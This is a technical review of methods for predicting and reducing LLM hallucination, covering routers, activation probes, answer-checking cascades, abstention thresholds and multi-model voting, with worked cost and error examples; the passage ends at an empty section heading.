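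Data from Watson and colleagues suggest that such consistency is common. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo answered about 200,000 questions six times each, without a passage or answer options. All six answers were right on 44.2% of the questions and all six were wrong on 32.6%, leaving 23.2% with a mixture. Agreement among the answers was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.80 (1 would be perfect agreement). Many of the failures were therefore probably the same error repeated, although repeated refusals would look equally consistent. Repeated errors are a problem for a measure meant to catch hallucination, because confident errors matter most under Kim and colleagues' definition.

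### A router with four actions

*Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement* (Nandakishor, 2025) describes another router, which combines three signs of uncertainty and can do more than change models. It is built around SmolLM2, a model with only 360 million parameters. The router compares the model's internal representation of the prompt with an embedding from a separate program, checks whether the representation settles in the later layers, and gets a confidence score from a small neural network. It then uses a weighted sum of the three to choose an action.

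| Confidence score | Action |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | SmolLM2 answers |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | SmolLM2 answers with retrieved documents |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | A larger model answers |
| Below 0.35 | A person reviews the prompt |

Nandakishor trained the system on 72 examples, which he sorted by type of question into high, medium and low confidence. "Explain machine learning" scored high and "what is my personal email address" scored low. Almost any classifier could separate those two, and neither resembles the difficult case of an ordinary-looking question about an obscure person.

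The tests used questions from three factual benchmarks, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, as well as synthetic sets with inserted errors. The paper does not report the number of test questions.

| System | Hallucinations detected | False alarms | F1 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified baseline | 42% | 15% | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several samples | 68% | 12% | 0.76 | 4.2 |
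| Retrieval for every prompt | 71% | 8% | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| Four-action router | 74% | 9% | 0.82 | 1.6 |

The large improvement over the baseline in the first row deserves little weight. If the F1 score measures hallucination detection, the baseline's figures are impossible, because a detector that finds 42% of hallucinations cannot score above 0.59 even with no false alarms. The strongest comparison is retrieval for every prompt. The router's F1 score is only 0.02 higher, but its 43% lower cost is more notable.

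These results also cannot separate the effect of retrieval from that of changing models. The paper doesn't report how often the router took each action, how accurate the final answers were, or how the larger model would have done on every prompt. A fair test would run both models on the same questions, with and without retrieval. Retrieval alone could account for much of any gain. In Cho and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 53% of questions from the SQuAD dataset correctly without the source passage and 67% with it.

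### Probes that read a model's activations

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. They exist before the model writes its first word. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the answer will be right. In the simplest version, the predicted risk is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

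where $h$ is a list of activations, usually from the end of the prompt, and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from training. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, grades the answers and saves the activations.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen prompt on which the model fails than to a randomly chosen prompt on which the model succeeds. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

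*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) samples ten answers per question and trains each probe on the share that are wrong, because a single graded answer depends partly on chance. The probe also learns which words in the prompt to weight most. Across five models with up to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and from 0.59 to 0.75 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Asking the models to rate their own confidence gave an AUROC of at most 0.61 on any of the three datasets, and predicting from question length did no better.

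Predictors that score this well are useful but still leave many errors. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 prompts correctly and 300 wrongly, and a probe has an AUROC of 0.80. If the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 20% of the prompts the model would get right will also flag about 64% of those it would get wrong. That is about 140 prompts from the first group and 191 from the second. A system that declines all 331 avoids 191 wrong answers but loses 140 right ones. If it instead sends them to a second model that answers 30% of the 191 and 90% of the 140 correctly, it gains 57 right answers and loses 14. If the second model never abstains, wrong answers fall by only 43, so the benefit depends on what the system does with flagged prompts as much as on the quality of the probe.

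*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) used probes to choose among five options on mathematics problems. Three were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at different levels of reasoning effort, and the other two were 7-billion-parameter models. The router applied the usual selection rule to the probes' predictions. On the MATH benchmark, it matched the best option's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, it matched the best option's 93.3% at 37% lower cost. The study did not measure hallucination.

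The probes worked less well when the model reasoned more. As reasoning effort increased from low to high, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still held information that the linear probe missed.

Such probes need access to the model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models. Each model needs its own probe, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev also trained a separate one for each dataset. To compare five models on a new prompt, a router would have to run the prompt through all five, although it could stop before any of them wrote an answer.

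### Using one model to predict others

*LLM Router*, from NVIDIA (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), trains a network to predict from an open model's activations on a prompt whether other models would answer correctly. The other models can be closed, because training requires only their graded answers. With Qwen3.5-122B as the open model, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 across 11 large models, including GPT-5. For some open models, Qwen's activations predicted success better than the model's own did.

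| Model pool | Single best model | Gain of the best router using text features | Gain of the router using activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 8.3 points | 10.9 points |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |

In the third and newest pool, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, activations added almost nothing to what the text already provided. One reason is that there was less to gain, since all nine models were right on 52.5% of the questions and all were wrong on 12.8%. The tests covered academic questions and programming, and measured only correctness.

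Activations may help more with unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where text embeddings do badly. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) held out each group of tasks in turn from a router's training data, then tested the router on that group. Each choice was scored by its quality minus a cost penalty. On RouterBench, a nearest-neighbour router using text embeddings scored 0.6615, against 0.6618 for the single best model. With the same selection rule, replacing the embeddings with activations from a small Qwen model raised the score to 0.7007. This is partly because the activations more often matched a prompt with others that required the same answer format, such as multiple choice, but knowing the format does little to help a router tell a famous person from an obscure one.

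Routers still perform worse on questions that differ greatly from their training data. When Varshney and colleagues excluded Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, from the training data, their router's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and its average AUROC was only 0.64.

One model's activations can reveal gaps in another model's knowledge. For factual questions, this is probably because models often lack the same facts. These shared gaps make the risk of hallucination easier to predict, but they leave fewer prompts on which switching models would help.

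### When a prompt is risky for every model

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture, taken from Arabic Wikipedia. Each model answered every question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were correct and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

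Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. In pairs of models from different families, 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both. Much of this overlap arises because every model lacked most of the facts, but it was still 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce. Of the facts known to at least one model in a pair, only 16% to 61% were known to both.

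A router could use the facts that only one model can recall. Suppose two models can each recall 14% of a set of facts, and both can recall 40% of the facts that at least one can. Together they cover 20%. A perfect router would raise the share of facts recalled from 14% to 20%, but questions about the other 80% would still require abstention or retrieval.

Sending such a prompt to a model that reasons longer does little to prevent a wrong answer. On a subset of the Arabic questions, raising gpt-oss-120b's effort from low to high used about 18 times as many reasoning tokens but reduced the wrong-answer rate only from 80.8% to 73.6%. Switching models could still prevent a false answer if the second model declines, but a model's tendency to decline also varies by prompt. Llama-3.1-8B hedged on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic but only 5.0% of those it didn't know in English, so a router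 can't assume it is equally cautious in both languages.

A prediction of risk alone therefore doesn't tell a system what to do. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with a different remedy for models that answer questions about images, a cautionary prompt added only when the predicted risk was high. For one model, this raised the F1 score by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while a perfect choice of when to add the prompt could have raised it by 2.7 to 5.2 points. Uncertainty before the answer poorly predicted whether the prompt would correct an error or cause one.

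Aijaz and colleagues also simulated a gate that decides whether a model should answer. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-12B in Arabic.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Gate, then answer or decline | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% |
| Gate, then answer or use idealised retrieval | 87.3% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

The gate samples one answer and lets the model answer again only if the sample was correct. A real system could not do this because it would need the reference answer, so the 1.6% is a best case. Most of the improvement also comes from declining to answer. On this set of questions, a system that declined everything would give no wrong answers and lose only 6.9 right answers per 100 questions.

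This is the closest available test of whether predicting hallucination helps reduce it, but it involves only one model at a time. As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare the hallucination rate of a routed pool with that of its single best model. A fair comparison would need to let the single best model decline to answer when its predicted risk of hallucination is high. Otherwise, a benefit of abstention could be mistaken for a benefit of routing, as it might be in *Switchcraft*.

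## Checking an answer, then trying another model or declining

A cascade checks a finished answer, then keeps it, tries another model or declines to answer. For example, the check can be a program that runs code to see whether it works, or compares a date with the document it is supposed to come from.

Suppose a user asks when a canal opened, and a small, cheap model answers "1859". A check scores this answer 0.41, below the operator's threshold of 0.70, so the cascade discards it and sends the prompt to a large model, which answers "1869". If this answer scores 0.88, the user receives it. If it scores 0.50, the cascade can try a third model, decline, or return the answer anyway. The simplest cascades return the last model's answer whatever its score, so they decline only if that model declines.

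### FrugalGPT

The best-known early cascade of language models was meant to save money, not to prevent hallucination. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, compared 12 commercial models whose prices differed by up to a factor of 100. In one test, the models classified financial headlines by which way they suggested the price of gold was moving. An optimiser chose three of the models, their order and the score thresholds for accepting an answer. Every headline went first to GPT-J. DistilBERT, a text classifier much smaller than any of the 12 models, then used the headline and the answer to score how likely the answer was to be correct. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade returned the answer. Otherwise it tried J1-Large, with a threshold of 0.37. If that answer also scored too low, the cascade returned GPT-4's answer.

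This cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for every headline, and its accuracy was 1.5% higher. It could beat GPT-4 because cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong, as GPT-J was on about 6% of the headlines. Across three datasets, cascades that matched the accuracy of the best single model cost 59% to 98% less. The models are long outdated, and none of the tests measured hallucination. Chen and colleagues warn that a cascade needs labelled training examples similar to the prompts it will receive. Such examples are much easier to collect for headlines about gold than for a general assistant.

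### A cascade on 100 prompts

In a hypothetical test, a small model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly and the other 20 wrongly. A check flags 16 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 8 of the 80 correct ones. The cascade sends these 24 prompts to a large model, which correctly answers 60% of the prompts that the small model gets wrong and 95% of those that the small model gets right.

| Small model's answer | Result of the check | Prompts | Model that gives the final answer | Final answers that are wrong |
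|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Flagged | 16 | Large | 6.4 |
| Wrong | Missed | 4 | Small | 4.0 |
| Right | Flagged | 8 | Large | 0.4 |
| Right | Passed | 72 | Small | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 10.8 |

The large model alone would get 12 prompts wrong, made up of 40% of 20 prompts and 5% of the other 80. The cascade makes slightly fewer errors, although it calls the large model for only 24 prompts. It keeps 72 correct answers from the small model, and the large model would have got 3.6 of those prompts wrong. It also keeps four wrong answers that the check missed, but the large model would have corrected only 2.4 of them.

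If a call costs $0.001 for the small model and $0.02 for the large one, the cascade costs $0.10 + $0.48 = $0.58, against $2.00 for the large model alone. These figures exclude the cost of checking all 100 answers, and the saving disappears if each check costs more than about 1.4 cents.

Almost all of the improvement depends on the check. If it flagged 24% of the prompts at random, about 18 answers would be wrong, which is also what a random-mix baseline of the same cost would achieve. If the check flags a share $d$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the correct ones, the number of wrong answers is

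$$20 - 12d + 4f.$$

When $f$ is 10%, the cascade beats the large model only if the check catches more than 70% of the small model's errors. Even a perfect check leaves 8 wrong answers, because neither model gets those prompts right.

### When low confidence is a good reason to escalate

Many cascades escalate a prompt when the first model's confidence is low. This can be the wrong rule, as Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, show. Let $p_1(q)$ and $p_2(q)$ be the chances that the first and second models are right on prompt $q$, and let $c$ be the cost of calling the second model, on the same scale. The best rule is to escalate when

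$$p_2(q) - p_1(q) > c.$$

The first model's confidence is evidence only about its own chance of being right, $p_1$. Suppose a small model has a 40% chance of being right on prompt A and a 60% chance on prompt B, while a large model's chances are 45% and 90%. A rule that escalates the least confident answers first would send A to the large model before B, even though escalating A gains only 5 percentage points and escalating B gains 30.

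Confidence is a good enough guide when the large model has the biggest advantage on the prompts where the small model is least reliable. This is true, for example, if the large model is equally reliable on every prompt. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence did worse when the second model was a specialist, when some training labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. In one experiment, the second model had trained mostly on pictures of dogs, and the confidence rule also sent it pictures of other things. A small network trained to predict when the second model would do better avoided some of these mistakes, but it sometimes overfitted its training data.

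Those experiments all used image classifiers, so the effects may be larger or smaller with language models, but the rule holds for any two models. For hallucination, the most important exception is probably a fact that neither model knows, because sending the prompt to the second model only produces another, more expensive guess.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treat a cascade as a series of routing decisions. At each step, the system estimates the quality and cost of stopping and of running further models, then picks the option with the highest quality minus λ times cost, the usual selection rule. It revises its estimates after each answer. In one of their examples, the small model's answer looks poor, so the system lowers its quality estimates to 0.3 for the small model and 0.6 for the large one. If the large model costs 2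 units, continuing raises estimated quality by 0.3 but adds a penalty of 2λ, so the system continues only if λ is below 0.15.

A fixed confidence threshold is the special case in which the estimates for later models are the same for every prompt. Dekoninck and colleagues call the more general method cascade routing. It can start with any model and skip others. For example, it might start with the large model and then try the small one if the large model's answer looks bad.

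They conclude that a cascade is worth its extra calls only if checking an answer reveals much more about its quality than the prompt did. Their results on SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs, fit this. The system could check each attempt by running the benchmark's own tests. With ten models, cascade routing averaged 54.2 across a range of budgets, compared with 40.5 for a router. A conventional threshold cascade scored only 38.5 despite having a perfect check. Because each result was either a pass or a fail, the cascade could not estimate whether another call was worthwhile, so it either accepted every first attempt or kept calling models until one passed.

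On academic questions and mathematics, where the check relied on token probabilities, cascade routing beat the other methods by at most 1.2 points. These tests measured correctness. There is no test suite for checking a fact recalled from memory, so checks on factual answers are probably closer to the weaker checks based on token probabilities.

### Ways to check an answer

The check that takes the least compute uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) explores this approach and contrasts it with FrugalGPT's scorer, which uses only the text of the prompt and the answer. Multiplying the probabilities penalises long answers. Ten tokens at 95% each give 60%, less than the 64% for two tokens at 80% each. Averaging avoids that problem, but the high probabilities of predictable words can then mask the low probability of a guessed date.

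Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether such checks work on small models. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that average token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token, was near zero for right and wrong answers alike, so no threshold could separate them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that entropy separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. Both could be true, because stated confidence is easy to outperform. When asked for a percentage, models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

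A system can ask the model for this percentage along with the answer or in a follow-up question. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* describes experiments in which neither method produced percentages that matched correctness well, though self-checking did help in cascades that combined it with worked examples or extra training. In another method, P(True), the system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

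Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement, as semantic entropy does, is usually more informative than the model's stated confidence but costs more. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement distinguished right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence, at about ten times the cost. It advises against routing on stated confidence alone. In the 100-prompt example, taking nine extra samples per prompt from the small model would add $0.90 and raise the cascade's cost to $1.48.

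*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested three signals of correctness with GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement had the strongest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence gave the best trade-off between errors and the share of questions answered. With only 50 questions, these differences could be due to chance, and the paper concludes that none of the three signals is reliable enough to use alone for deciding when to abstain.

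A separate grader can be a small trained classifier, like FrugalGPT's, or another language model. *Token-Level Truth*, from the developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, estimates that using GPT-4 as a judge takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents per answer. At 1 cent, the cascade in the example would cost $1.58. At 3 cents it would cost $3.58, more than sending every prompt to the large model. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers and those written in a style like their own.

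All these checks estimate whether an answer is correct. Comparing the answer with a source document tests directly for hallucination in the older sense, a statement that the source does not support. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) proposes splitting an answer into claims and marking each as supported, unsupported or unknown. An unknown claim never counts as supported. The system looks for more evidence, asks the user to clarify, escalates or abstains.

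### HaluGate

HaluGate checks answers against a source. It is built into the vLLM Semantic Router, which also chooses which model answers each prompt. In the developers' example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A lookup tool returns "1887-1889" and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

HaluGate first uses a classifier to decide whether a prompt needs fact-checking. The classifier should select "When was Einstein born?" and skip a request for a poem. It was right on 96.4% of validation prompts. But its training data classed programming tasks as needing no check, so HaluGate would probably skip requests like those that led models to invent software packages.

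If the prompt calls for facts and a source is available, a second model takes the source, the question and the answer as input and estimates whether the source fails to support each token of the answer. HaluGate flags tokens that score above 0.8 and joins neighbouring ones into passages, here "1950" and "500 meters". A third model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then compares each passage with the source. HaluGate reports an error if the source contradicts the passage, marks the passage as unverifiable if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and drops the flag as a false alarm if the source supports it.

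The token-level detector is weak on its own, with an F1 score of 59% on unsupported text. It misses nearly half of that text, and about a third of its flags are false alarms. The inference model can remove false alarms but cannot recover what the detector missed, so the complete system still misses nearly half of the unsupported text, or more if the inference model wrongly clears some flags. It may catch a larger share of bad answers, since flagging one unsupported passage is enough to catch an answer that contains several.

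Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *vLLM Semantic Router* that accuracy tests of HaluGate on standard benchmarks are still in preparation. Until those results appear, there is little reason to assume that HaluGate catches 80% of wrong answers, as the check in the 100-prompt example does. If it caught 53%, the cascade would leave about 14 wrong answers, two more than the large model alone.

Speed is HaluGate's clearer advantage. The developers report these delays, in milliseconds:

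| Step | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the prompt | 12 | 28 |
| Extract the tool's result | 1 | 3 |
| Detect unsupported tokens | 45 | 89 |
| Compare flagged passages with the source | 18 | 42 |
| Total | 76 | 162 |

Delays depend on the hardware and the length of the source. Liu and colleagues measured a median of 55 milliseconds for the prompt classifier alone. Detection takes about 365 milliseconds for a 16,000-token source. Both delays are short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that the developers say a model typically takes to write an answer.

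When HaluGate flags an answer, the operator can have it block the answer and return an error, add a warning to the text, log the problem, or put a warning in the response's headers, which software can read but users normally do not see. Only blocking is sure to keep the false statement from the user. None of these options sends the prompt to another model, though an operator could write an application that reads the header and resends the prompt to a larger model. The router's own cascade, AutoMix, escalates based on each model's judgement of its own answer, not on HaluGate's flags.

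HaluGate also cannot check an answer if neither the user nor a tool has supplied a source, so it marks the answer as unverified. If a model answers from memory that Einstein was born in 1900, the answer gets the same mark as one with the correct year, 1879. HaluGate therefore cannot detect the kind of error that AA-Omniscience measures. Even with a source, it tests only whether the answer is faithful to that source, so it will pass a false date copied correctly from a faulty database.

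### Declining as the last step

A cascade can check the last model's answer too, and decline if the score is too low. Suppose that in the 100-prompt example the check flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones for both models. The table shows what happens if each system declines instead of returning a flagged answer.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Cost before checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
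| Small model | 80 | 20 | 0 | $0.10 |
| Small model, declining when flagged | 72 | 4 | 24 | $0.10 |
| Cascade | 89.2 | 10.8 | 0 | $0.58 |
| Cascade, declining if the large model's answer is flagged | 87.5 | 5.4 | 7.2 | $0.58 |
| Large model | 88 | 12 | 0 | $2.00 |
| Large model, declining when flagged | 79.2 | 2.4 | 18.4 | $2.00 |

Declining removes more of the small model's wrong answers than escalation does, but escalation leaves fewer questions unanswered. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses $L$ points, the cascade that can decline has the best score of the six when $L$ is between about 0.3 and 2.8. Above 2.8, the large model with a check on every answer does better, because the cascade does not recheck the four errors that the check missed at the start.

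The threshold determines how many questions go unanswered. If the scores are calibrated, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds answers that are right about 85% of the time, so every 100 extra answers include about 15 errors. Whether the extra answers are worth those errors depends on $L$, and the best threshold is again $L/(1+L)$.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested how much a better check improves this trade-off. They had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions without documents. A filter released an answer only if its estimated chance of being correct was above a threshold, either 0.65 or 0.85. One filter used P(True), calibrated on 500 other questions. The other used a selector, made by training an adapter for the same model on 8,000 graded answers. Averaged over both thresholds, the results per 100 questions were:

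| Filter | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Trained selector | 30.9 | 26.4 | 4.5 |

The selector released about 11 more right answers without adding wrong ones. The share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%, but the wrong-answer rate hardly changed. Some of the "wrong" answers may be acceptable because grading required an exact match with a listed answer, but a partial human review upheld the finding.

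The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. Terven and colleagues kept the calibration from the trivia questions. The selector still beat P(True), but it scored worse than declining every question. They also tried using reinforcement learning to train the model itself to decline, and found no consistent improvement.

Stating the threshold in the prompt is simpler than building a filter, but it may not work. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. Larger models may do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence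 to Drive Behavior* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

An external filter releases fewer answers at a higher threshold, but it can still release wrong ones. When Moon calibrated a filter on one set of questions and used it on another, the filter scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the plain "I abstain" instruction. Operators should therefore calibrate any filter on prompts like those their users send.

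#### Declining before escalation

A cascade can also decline before it calls the large model. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, give the small model two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the cascade returns an answer that scores 0.9, escalates one that scores 0.5, and declines immediately if the score is 0.1. This works because the models' errors are correlated, so when the small model's score is very low, the large model would often decline too.

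Compared with letting only the last model decline, early abstention reduced cost by 13% and the wrong-answer rate by a relative 5%, from 13.7% to 13.0%, on average across six benchmarks. Abstentions rose by 4.1 percentage points, so the cascades declined about four more prompts out of 100 to avoid less than one wrong answer. The main benefit was the lower cost. Zellinger and colleagues also combined errors, cost and abstentions into one loss, where lower is better. It fell by 7.3% on news summaries but rose by 2.0% on TriviaQA, the benchmark closest to recalling facts from memory.

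In a cascade, the small model may also reply "I don't know". Passing the question to the large model makes sense if that model might have the answer. But if the large model makes up an answer, the cascade has replaced an abstention with a hallucination. A check that scores only correctness gives the abstention a low score and may give the made-up answer a higher one.

### Added delay

An escalated prompt takes longer than one sent straight to the large model. Suppose the small model takes 2 seconds, the large one takes 10, and a fast check takes 0.1. If 24% of prompts escalate, the average wait is 2 + 0.1 + 2.4 = 4.5 seconds, less than half of the large model's 10. But an escalated prompt takes 12.1 seconds. If a language model that takes 3 seconds does the check instead, the average wait rises to 7.4 seconds and the wait for an escalated prompt to 15.

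Many assistants show an answer while the model is still writing it. A cascade that checks whole answers must either hold the text back until the check finishes or risk withdrawing something the user has already read. The wait before the first word may matter more to users than the average time to a complete answer.

### Checks that share the model's mistakes

Like semantic entropy, other checks based on a model's own consistency can miss its most confident errors. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that combines agreement among three samples ($A$), stability when the question is reworded ($P$), and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text ($C$). The gate blocks an answer if

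$$1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55.$$

GPT-4o should have abstained when a question's two sources contradicted each other, but it tended to pick one source and stick to it. Its answers typically had an $A$ of at least 0.67, a $P$ of at least 0.46 and a $C$ of at least 0.26. Even at those minimum values the formula gives 0.54, just under the limit, and the gate let through 7 of the 10 answers. Simply instructing GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all 10, but it also made the model decline one of 10 questions it could have answered. The test is small and the models are old, but it clearly shows that a model can answer consistently without adequate support.

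A grader from another developer may avoid some of these blind spots, but models from different companies also share many errors. The effect on the final error count depends on which errors the check misses. In the 100-prompt example, the large model can correct 12 of the small model's 20 errors and gets the other 8 wrong too. If the four errors that the check misses are all among the 12, the cascade ends with 12.4 wrong answers, slightly more than the large model alone. If all four are among the 8, it ends with 8.4, because escalating those prompts would not have helped.

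A check that shares the large model's mistakes may therefore do little harm when it only decides whether to escalate, but it does much more when it decides whether to decline, because the cascade can avoid a false answer on those 8 prompts only by declining.

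## Asking several models and comparing their answers

A router sends each question to the one model it predicts will give the best answer. The main alternative is to ask several models the same question and return the most common answer. This costs more, but it can expose an error that one model repeats every time.

Suppose four models each answer a question about a canal's opening ten times, and the correct year is 1869.

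| Model | 1869 | 1859 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Whole team | 24 | 14 | 2 |

Model A's answers have a semantic entropy of 0, although they are all wrong. Across the team, 1869 wins the vote, and the entropy is

$$-(0.60\ln 0.60 + 0.35\ln 0.35 + 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.82.$$

The vote corrects A's mistake. The high entropy is a sign that the answer may be unreliable, so a cautious system might decline to answer here even though the vote is right.

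### Forty answers from a team

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested this method with 15 models on 11 tasks. The tasks were arithmetic word problems, GPQA-Diamond, eight MMLU subjects such as virology and jurisprudence, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For each question they collected 40 answers, an equal number from each model in a team, and grouped them by meaning. Every answer was either a number or a choice from a list, so a program did the grouping. The largest group supplied the team's answer, and the entropy across the groups measured its uncertainty.

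They compared each team with its own members, giving each member all 40 samples. The baselines were the highest-scoring, median and lowest-scoring members. The highest-scoring member was the hardest to beat, but an operator often could not identify it in advance.

The table shows results for 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models. AUROC here measures how well entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. The last column gives accuracy on the answers left after the system rejects the most uncertain ones, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The brackets show the share of teams that improved.

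| Baseline | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | +1.33% (92%) | +1.84% (92%) | +2.75% (100%) |
| Median member | +3.70% (99%) | +5.63% (100%) | +5.39% (100%) |
| Worst member | +9.67% (100%) | +18.80% (100%) | +16.20% (100%) |

These are relative changes, so the gains over the best member are small. If that member scored 75%, the team would score about 76%, and an AUROC of 0.75 would rise to about 0.76. The 586 teams also draw their members from the same pool of 15, so their results are not independent.

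Till and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, reasoning that more right answers generally mean fewer false ones. But accuracy counts an arithmetic mistake the same as an invented fact. Accuracy after rejection is a closer measure of hallucination, because a system scores higher if it withholds answers that are probably wrong. The models tested are also old. Most were open-weight, with 6 to 141 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, and none was among the leading models of late 2025.

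### Why the members need to be evenly matched

The results depend heavily on which models are in the team. Till and colleagues scored each model on ten other MMLU subjects, then called a team strong if its models averaged at least 70% and evenly matched if the standard deviation of their scores was at most 5 points.

| Teams | Number | Beat best member on accuracy | Beat best member on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
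| Strong and evenly matched | 586 | 92% | 92% |
| Strong | 1,580 | 95% | 81% |
| Evenly matched | 928 | 90% | 68% |
| Chosen at random | 1,000 | 66% | 8% |

A randomly chosen team of models was usually slightly more accurate than its best member but was worse at detecting its own errors. Weak models disagree even on questions that the strong ones answer correctly, which raises the entropy of right answers and makes them look like guesses. But near-unanimous agreement in these teams still helped indicate whether an answer was correct. An operator who releases only answers with very low entropy might therefore still benefit from a weaker team, though it would decline more questions.

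Teams of strong models beat their best members more reliably than teams of weak models did. Till and colleagues suggest this is because a capable model makes more plausible guesses and tends to repeat them, so a test of its own consistency misses them and other models become more useful as a check. They acknowledge that strong models also share more errors, which would reduce the benefit, and their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

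Voting among newer models also works better when the models are similarly strong. Chen formed every possible team of three from 15 models current in June 2026 and took a simple vote within each team. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the team's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. On an easier mixture of tests, it was 2 points less accurate.

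Chen then compared three answers from a mixed team with three from the single best model, using only six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. The mixed team did better by 2.7 points on average, and the gain ranged from 1 to 5 points over 60 ways of dividing up the samples. This is probably because different models were less likely to make the same errors. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for answers from different models. The evidence is still thin, because the gain was smaller and could have been chance both on MATH-500, where it was 2 points, and when the answers were combined in another way. Chen measured correctness throughout.

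### Cheaper than 40 samples, dearer than one

Till and colleagues found that teams often cost less than their strongest member did. This is a comparison with asking that member 40 times. With the prices from the cascade example, 2 cents a call for a large model and 0.1 cents for a small one, the costs per question are:

| System | Cost |
|---|---|
| Large model, 40 answers | $0.80 |
| Large and small model, 20 answers each | $0.42 |
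| Large model, one answer | $0.02 |

The team saves almost half the cost of repeated sampling because half its answers come from the cheap model, but it still costs 21 times as much as the single call a router would usually make. Most of the expense comes from the number of samples, so a team that takes one answer from each of three models would be far cheaper, though it would measure disagreement much more crudely.

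### Catching errors that a model repeats

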